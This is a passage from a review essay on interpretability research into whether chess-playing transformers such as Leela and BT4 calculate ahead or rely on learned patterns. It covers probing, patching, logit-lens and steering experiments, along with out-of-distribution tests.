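p.b. had considered filtering with a weaker network but expected critics to object to that too. They could say that p.b. had picked puzzles that transformers are bad at and then shown that a bigger transformer is also bad at them. Each method of selection does favour one side. The filter that Jenner and colleagues used leaves the puzzles where look-ahead is most likely to appear. p.b. chose problems far from Leela's training, where it is least likely to work. Applying p.b.'s comparison of policy and value to the filtered puzzles would be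 more informative than either study alone. Jenner and colleagues came part of the way when they showed that interfering with L12H12 also lowers Leela's estimate of its winning chances.

By the end, p.b. and Jenner disagreed less than their titles and opening arguments suggest. p.b. conceded that the results were consistent with Leela relying mostly on patterns and occasionally benefiting from look-ahead, but still thought they ruled out deliberate calculation as a substantial part of its skill. Jenner thought "ruling out" went too far, but found it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength. He had already said that the look-ahead mechanisms seemed much rarer in random positions than in his puzzles. He also expected most of Leela's parameters to store knowledge and patterns.

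Jenner and p.b. continued to disagree about what learning to search would look like. p.b. expected a turning point in training, at which a network replaces much of its stored knowledge with a compact algorithm, as small networks sometimes do on toy tasks. Jenner saw no reason to expect one. p.b. also suggested retraining Leela on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to checkmate Black, because a general look-ahead algorithm should adapt quickly to the new goal, while most learned patterns would be useless. Jenner expected Leela to learn faster than a new network, but mostly because of the patterns it had already learned, so this experiment might not have settled their disagreement. He said he knew of no experiment on which he and p.b. would clearly make different predictions.

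### A transformer tested on positions it never saw

p.b.'s test had to assume that composed problems were unlike Leela's training data. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, controlled the training data themselves. They trained a new transformer of 270 million parameters, the size of DeepMind's largest model, on DeepMind's positions and Stockfish's preferred moves. Before training, they removed about 2.5 million of the 528 million positions: those with material that only pawn promotion can produce, such as three white queens or two white bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on positions of this kind and on stranger ones.

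They did not restrict the network to legal moves, so it had to learn the rules from examples. They measured how often its move was legal, how often that move matched Stockfish 17's first choice, and, for puzzles, how often the network found the full solution.

| Test positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | Full solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 58.8% |
| Unfamiliar puzzles (promoted pieces) | 99.6% | 67.7% | 54.7% |
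| Familiar game positions | 100% | 56.3% | – |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | – |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | – |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | – |
| Knights-and-rooks boards | 90.2% | 2.0% | – |

The network did almost as well on the unfamiliar puzzles as on the familiar ones, fully solving 4.1 percentage points fewer. With 1,000 puzzles in each set, that gap is less than twice its standard error of 2.2 points, so it may be partly chance. But the unfamiliar puzzles had slightly shorter solutions, averaging 3.4 moves against 3.7, which may have offset some of the difficulty of unfamiliar positions.

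Like the puzzle scores of DeepMind's models, this is good evidence against reliance on memorised boards but much weaker evidence against reliance on multi-move patterns, which still apply when the extra queen plays no part in the tactic. A test of p.b.'s prediction needs puzzles in which the unfamiliar feature changes whether the tactic works, as the bishop's block does. Mészáros and colleagues didn't select their puzzles for this.

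### Shuffled starting positions

Agreement with Stockfish is a poor measure of skill in the starting positions of Chess960 (Fischer random chess), because many first moves are about equally good. The choice of moves is more revealing. The network moved the queen's pawn or the c-pawn two squares in 72% of the 959 positions, while Stockfish did so in 28% and spread its choices over many other moves. The network seems to have carried over opening moves from normal chess, largely regardless of where the pieces stood.

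The network also did worse at Chess960 than at normal chess in a tournament of full games against weakened versions of Stockfish. It scored 61% at normal chess and 36% at Chess960, and its rating relative to the tournament average fell from +88 to −110. On Lichess its ratings for the two games were nearly equal, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues conclude that it plays Chess960 almost as well as normal chess against the players there, and suggest that this is because people also rely on memorised openings and so play Chess960 less well themselves. But Lichess rates the two games separately, and the network's opponents averaged 1572 in normal chess and 2041 in Chess960. The tournament is the better comparison because the network faced the same opponents in both games.

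In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined DeepMind's original 270M model instead. They trained probes on the model's activations for normal positions to detect six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre, and then tested the probes on 240 Chess960 positions that experts had labelled. Accuracy fell by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, depending on the concept and the type of probe. They take this as a sign that the model relies on memorised patterns. However, probes trained and tested only on Chess960 often did no better, so the small Chess960 dataset may itself be harder to classify. The probes were also trained to detect strategic features rather than future moves, so the drop is only indirect evidence about look-ahead.

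### Legal moves and good moves

The knights-and-rooks boards are the most extreme test. White has a king, two to four rooks and three to fifteen knights against a lone black king. The network made a legal move 90.2% of the time, but it matched Stockfish's first choice on 2.0% of the boards and one of Stockfish's top ten on 13.8%. A board with nine knights and three rooks has very roughly 65 legal moves, so picking legal moves at random would give about 1.5% and 15%. The network's choices were no better than chance by this measure. The measure may be unfair to the network, since several moves could win equally fast with so many pieces.

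In Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, the network also played mostly legal moves (96%), but it finished last in its tournament and won about 15% of its games. Mészáros and colleagues conclude that it has learned to combine the rules of chess in new situations but has limited ability to adapt its strategy.

The legal moves show that the network has learned how a knight or a rook moves in a form that works on boards unlike any in its training. Both sides accept this. In p.b.'s bishop example, the pattern network has general circuits for where each piece can go, and lacks only the ability to chain them together for a combination it hasn't seen. p.b. would also predict the poor moves on the strangest boards, but those moves don't show that look-ahead is absent, since the network may have looked ahead and misjudged the unfamiliar positions at the end of a line.

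The four illegal moves on the unfamiliar puzzles are closer to the disputed case. All were moves by pinned pieces, which were illegal because they exposed their own king to attack. In one, the network moved Black's queen to g2, which would have been checkmate if the queen had not been pinned. The network chose a mating move but did not account for the pin, much as p.b.'s pattern network would. But it made this kind of mistake in only four of the 342 puzzles with a pinned piece on the board.

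It is also unclear how far these findings apply to Leela. Mészáros and colleagues trained their network by behavioural cloning, which gave the weakest puzzle results of the three training targets that Ruoss and colleagues compared. Their network reached a Lichess blitz rating of only 1493, mostly against bots, while DeepMind's model of the same size reached 2299. A network that weak may not have developed the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues describe, and Mészáros and colleagues did not look for future moves in its activations.

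## Longer lines, alternative moves and solutions that Leela discards

Jenner and colleagues followed a single winning line, mostly as far as its 3rd move. Cruz then looked for later moves and for a second line alongside the first. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines puzzles whose solution appears partway through the same network but not in its final output.

### The 5th and 7th moves

Leela's internals differ so much from one type of puzzle to another that Cruz gave each type a label. Each digit stands for a move, and moves with the same digit share a target square. The knight puzzle is a 112, because only its first two moves share a target square. In a 123, all three moves have different target squares. In an 11223, the opponent captures a piece on one square and another on a second square, and the fifth move goes to a third.

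Cruz found a signal for the 5th move in most types of puzzle and a faint one for the 7th. Patching the 7th move's target square had only a small effect, and a probe for that square did little better on Leela than on a network with random parameters. Cruz puts the limit of Leela's look-ahead at about the 7th move. But puzzles this long are scarce, and Cruz had to loosen the filters to collect about 2,200 of them.

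The 5th move matters most when it follows a sacrifice or an exchange. Patching its target square had a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, a moderate one in 11234 and hardly any in 11233, where the 5th move captures the piece that has just moved. Similarly, patching the 3rd move's target square had the strongest effect in 112 puzzles, a weaker one in 123 and the weakest in 122. Leela also reuses the attention head L12H12 at different depths. In 11223 puzzles, this head mainly carries information from the 5th move's target square to those of the 3rd and 1st moves, rather than linking the 3rd move to the 1st.

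A mechanism that works at several depths is hard to explain as a store of separate patterns, each learned for combinations of one length. But it isn't a general procedure for following any line, since no single head matters much in sets 122 and 123. Cruz also worked out the rule for L12H12 after seeing the results, and it has exceptions. In set 12334, for example, the head should mostly carry information from the 5th move, but it carries information from the 3rd.

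L12H12 also matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, matters more in longer lines that don't. Cruz suggests that Leela has mechanisms specific to checkmate. A general look-ahead procedure wouldn't obviously need this division, since it could follow the moves first and then judge the final position.

### Puzzles with two good lines

Internal search would require Leela to compare lines, so Cruz looked for puzzles in which its policy is split between two first moves. Leela had to give each first move a probability of at least 30%, and each expected reply and follow-up at least 70%. One of the two lines had to be correct and not end in checkmate, and the first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares. Only 609 of about four million Lichess puzzles qualified.

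Cruz then patched one square at a time, using altered boards that spoiled both lines. Patching the 1st move's target square in one line favoured the other line. Patching the 3rd move's target square in one line also often favoured the 1st move of the other. Leela therefore holds information about the later moves of both lines and uses it to choose between them. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one good line, and the groups Cruz shows results for contain only 36 to 111 puzzles each.

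Part of this effect follows from the way probabilities work. Suppose that Leela gives each of the two first moves 45% and all other moves together 10%. If patching lowers only the second move's score by 0.5, its weight shrinks by a factor of e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61, from 0.45 to 0.27. The first move's probability becomes

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.27 + 0.10) ≈ 0.55,

although nothing in the network's treatment of the first line has changed. The comparison may take place only in this last step.

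Evidence from the attention heads supports the same conclusion. L12H12 mostly handled the two lines independently, carrying information from each line's 3rd move to its own 1st move. But in a few positions that Cruz made by hand, with two different mates in two, the head also linked the 3rd move of one line to the 1st move of the other, which comparing two separate lines would not require.

The later network BT4 also uses largely separate features for rival moves. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* breaks BT4's activations into simpler features and finds the 100 that most affect each of its top two moves. On average, 7% of the features in the two lists combined appeared in both. When BT4 strongly preferred one move, the overlap fell to 1.6%. Some separation is expected because the important features are concentrated on each move's own squares. The overlap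 was higher (13.7%) for moves by the same piece, which share a starting square.

Cruz's test is the best evidence so far that Leela represents more than one line. The result meets a modest definition of internal search, in which the network evaluates several lines in parallel and plays the one with the best score. There is no sign that Leela abandons a failing line and tries another, as a search program does. Two learned multi-move patterns, each supporting a different first move, would also compete in this way. Cruz acknowledges that the results can't settle whether Leela is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

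### Reading a policy from each layer

Cruz noticed that L12H12 often carried information about the winning line even when Leela preferred a different move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* investigates such failures with the logit lens, a technique first used on language models. The lens takes the activations after a given layer and feeds them to the network's own policy output without what later layers would add. Because Leela's layers also rescale the activations, the team kept the later rescaling and zeroed only the later layers' contributions. This gives a full set of move probabilities for every layer. The lens has no trained parameters, so unlike a probe, it can't learn to work out the answer itself.

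The team played these policies against one another. Layers are numbered from 0 to 14.

| Policy read after | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input only | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (the full network) | 2268 |

Strength hardly changes between layers 5 and 11, then rises by more than 1,100 points in three layers. L12H12 and the other heads that link later moves to the first one are also in these layers. Until about layer 12, the policies' rankings of the moves have little in common with the final ranking, so the earlier policies aren't rough versions of the final one.

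In one puzzle, Black wins by sacrificing a knight on g3 and then giving mate with a rook on h6. The knight move first ranks highest at layer 6. A check that loses the queen replaces it at layers 9 and 10, and the rook move, played too early, replaces it at layer 12. The knight move ranks highest again at layer 13 and ends with a probability of 88%.

### Forgotten puzzles

In other puzzles, the correct first move is the top move at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. The team calls these puzzles forgotten. They used nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, and also required Leela to give each of the player's remaining moves a probability above 50% once the correct first move had been played for it. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solves. Forgotten puzzles also appeared in several other Leela networks.

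| | Forgotten | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 8,648 | 23,601 |
| Probability of the right move at layer 13 (median) | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Probability of the right move in the final output (median) | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Weight of the right move in the training target (mean) | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Value network's estimate of a win before the move (mean) | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| Value network's estimate of a win after the right move (mean) | 75.6% | 88.6% |
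| Best accuracy of the probe for the 3rd move | 79% | 90% |

Of the puzzles whose solutions Leela discards, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela plays a quiet move instead of the solution. Nearly half of the puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

For each forgotten puzzle, the team ran the tree search that produces the policy network's training target, using the original settings. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the right move. If these positions had occurred in training, the network would have learned to play the solution, so its training doesn't directly explain the forgetting. The final layer adds about 600 Elo overall, but on these puzzles it usually moves the policy further from the target.

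In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value network rates the position after the right move higher than the position after Leela's own choice. This comparison takes a new forward pass on each resulting position, so it doesn't show that the network detects the win in advance. From the puzzle position itself, the value network puts the chance of a win at only 21.6%.

These values also supply the comparison that was missing from the debate between p.b. and Jenner, who had looked at different kinds of puzzles. On p.b.'s composed problems, the value network gave about 40% even when the policy had found the first move. On the filtered puzzles that Leela solves, it gives 63.0%. Suppose that Leela recognises the win in a share s of these and values them at 88.6%, as it does after the right move, and that it values the rest like forgotten puzzles. Then

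21.6 + 67s = 63.0, so s ≈ 0.62,

compared with about 0.14 for the composed problems. The figure is very rough, because forgotten puzzles may simply look worse from the start. It does support Jenner's claim that a correct first move means more on his puzzles than on p.b.'s. It doesn't rule out patterns, since a reliable pattern would also justify a high value.

The low value for forgotten puzzles is some evidence against the idea that Leela has solved them internally. By the final layer, neither output indicates a won position. However, both outputs are computed from the same final activations, so whatever suppresses the right move there could also lower the value.

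### Steering Leela away from safe moves

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* attributes the forgetting to a learned preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these puzzles. To measure this preference, the team used the handwritten evaluation terms of an old version of Stockfish, such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they averaged the change that every legal move makes to a term, weighted by the layer's probability for that move:

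preference = Σ p(move) × change in the term.

If a policy gives 60% probability to a move that raises king safety by 20 points and 40% to one that lowers it by 10, its preference for king safety is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8. In positions from ordinary computer games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that made threats or exposed the enemy king. The late layers put increasing weight on moves that protected the network's own king or reduced the opponent's threats.

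The team then tried to reverse this shift. Again using ordinary games, they calculated which change to the activations would most affect each preference, and added it to all 64 squares at a chosen layer. The best setting reduced the weight Leela gave to the opponent's threats at layer 13, just before the final layer. Among puzzles in the general set of 10,000 that were not used to choose the setting, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. Across the whole set, Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The setting also recovered 71.7% of the separate forgotten puzzles. Random changes to the activations helped much less.

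So a preference for safety does seem to keep Leela from playing many correct moves. But in the general set, steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, compared with 62.4% of the forgotten ones. Those percentages imply that a little under half of the 519 gains came from puzzles with no earlier solution to restore. Aggressive play helps in puzzles, so a more aggressive player will solve more of them whether or not it had already found the answer. Solving more puzzles also doesn't necessarily mean playing better chess. The copy of BT4 that Miłosz and colleagues trained only on puzzles became much weaker in games.

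*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* describes a case in BT4 that resembles this fault. White can mate in one by capturing on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8% and prefers a pawn capture. When the researchers removed White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, the probability rose to 91.7%. Switching off the internal feature that registers this pawn had almost the same effect. The researchers suggest that the pawn makes the queen and king look secure, which tips BT4 towards cautious play, and they call this "defensive fixation". The evidence comes from one position, and the explanation is harder to check than the change in probability.

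### Look-ahead or a taste for forcing moves

The middle layers produce policies of only about 1,000 Elo that favour checks and captures. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution begins with a check, a capture or a sacrifice. A layer with this bias will sometimes rank the right move first without having solved the puzzle, and a puzzle counts as forgotten if this happens at any one of the intermediate layers. An apparently forgotten solution could therefore be a lucky guess that later layers, though generally better, wrongly replaced.

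*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* presents evidence against this. Jenner's three tests give similar results on forgotten puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. Patching the 3rd move's target square has an effect in the same layers, and the probe still recovers that move in most cases. Ablating the single connection in L12H12 lowers the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles.

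The team tested more directly whether the intermediate solution depends on the 3rd move, using 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which the right move ranked first at layer 13 and patching had shown a look-ahead effect. Cutting the L12H12 connection displaced the right move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when the team cut all the head's other connections instead. Also cutting a similar connection in a second head raised the figure to 44.4%. These are lower bounds, because the information may travel by other routes. Still, the right move stayed first after both cuts in more than half of the puzzles, so a tendency to favor forcing moves could explain many of them.

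The timing is also evidence against the idea that the middle layers guessed right by luck. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move ranks first after the final layer's attention step, when every attention head has run. It loses first place in the last step, which processes each square separately.

The team also checked whether steering merely makes Leela play more captures and checks. Evaluation terms that pick out such moves well did tend to steer better, with a moderate correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. But three of the four safety terms, including the opponent's threats, worked clearly better than this relationship predicts. The fourth, Leela's own king safety, worked only slightly better than predicted.

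Together these results make it unlikely that the solutions Leela discards in forgotten puzzles are only lucky guesses. They don't answer p.b.'s objection, which applies equally to Jenner's tests when they are repeated on new puzzles. A preference for safe moves could override a learned pattern as well as a calculation. The study shows that a process using the 3rd move's square often picks out the right move, which later processing then suppresses. It is still unclear whether the first process is calculation.

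### Changing a plan instead of breaking it

Most of the experiments on Leela damage part of its computation and measure how much worse it performs. A stronger test is to write a different plan into a network and see whether it carries that plan out. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) did this with a network that plays Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes onto targets. The researchers trained probes to predict, from each square's activations, which way the network would next push a box off that square. By altering these representations, they could make the network form and execute plans they had chosen. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explained how such a network builds its plans. It extends them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and retracts the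 last few steps when they run into an obstacle.

The nearest equivalent in a Leela network comes from the mate that BT4 missed. The queen's capture on h7 is mate partly because Black's rook doesn't defend that square. When the team copied the internal signal for "defended by the rook" onto h7, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.8% to 9.3%, as expected if they have interpreted the signal correctly. But that signal represents the current position, not a move that BT4 would play later.
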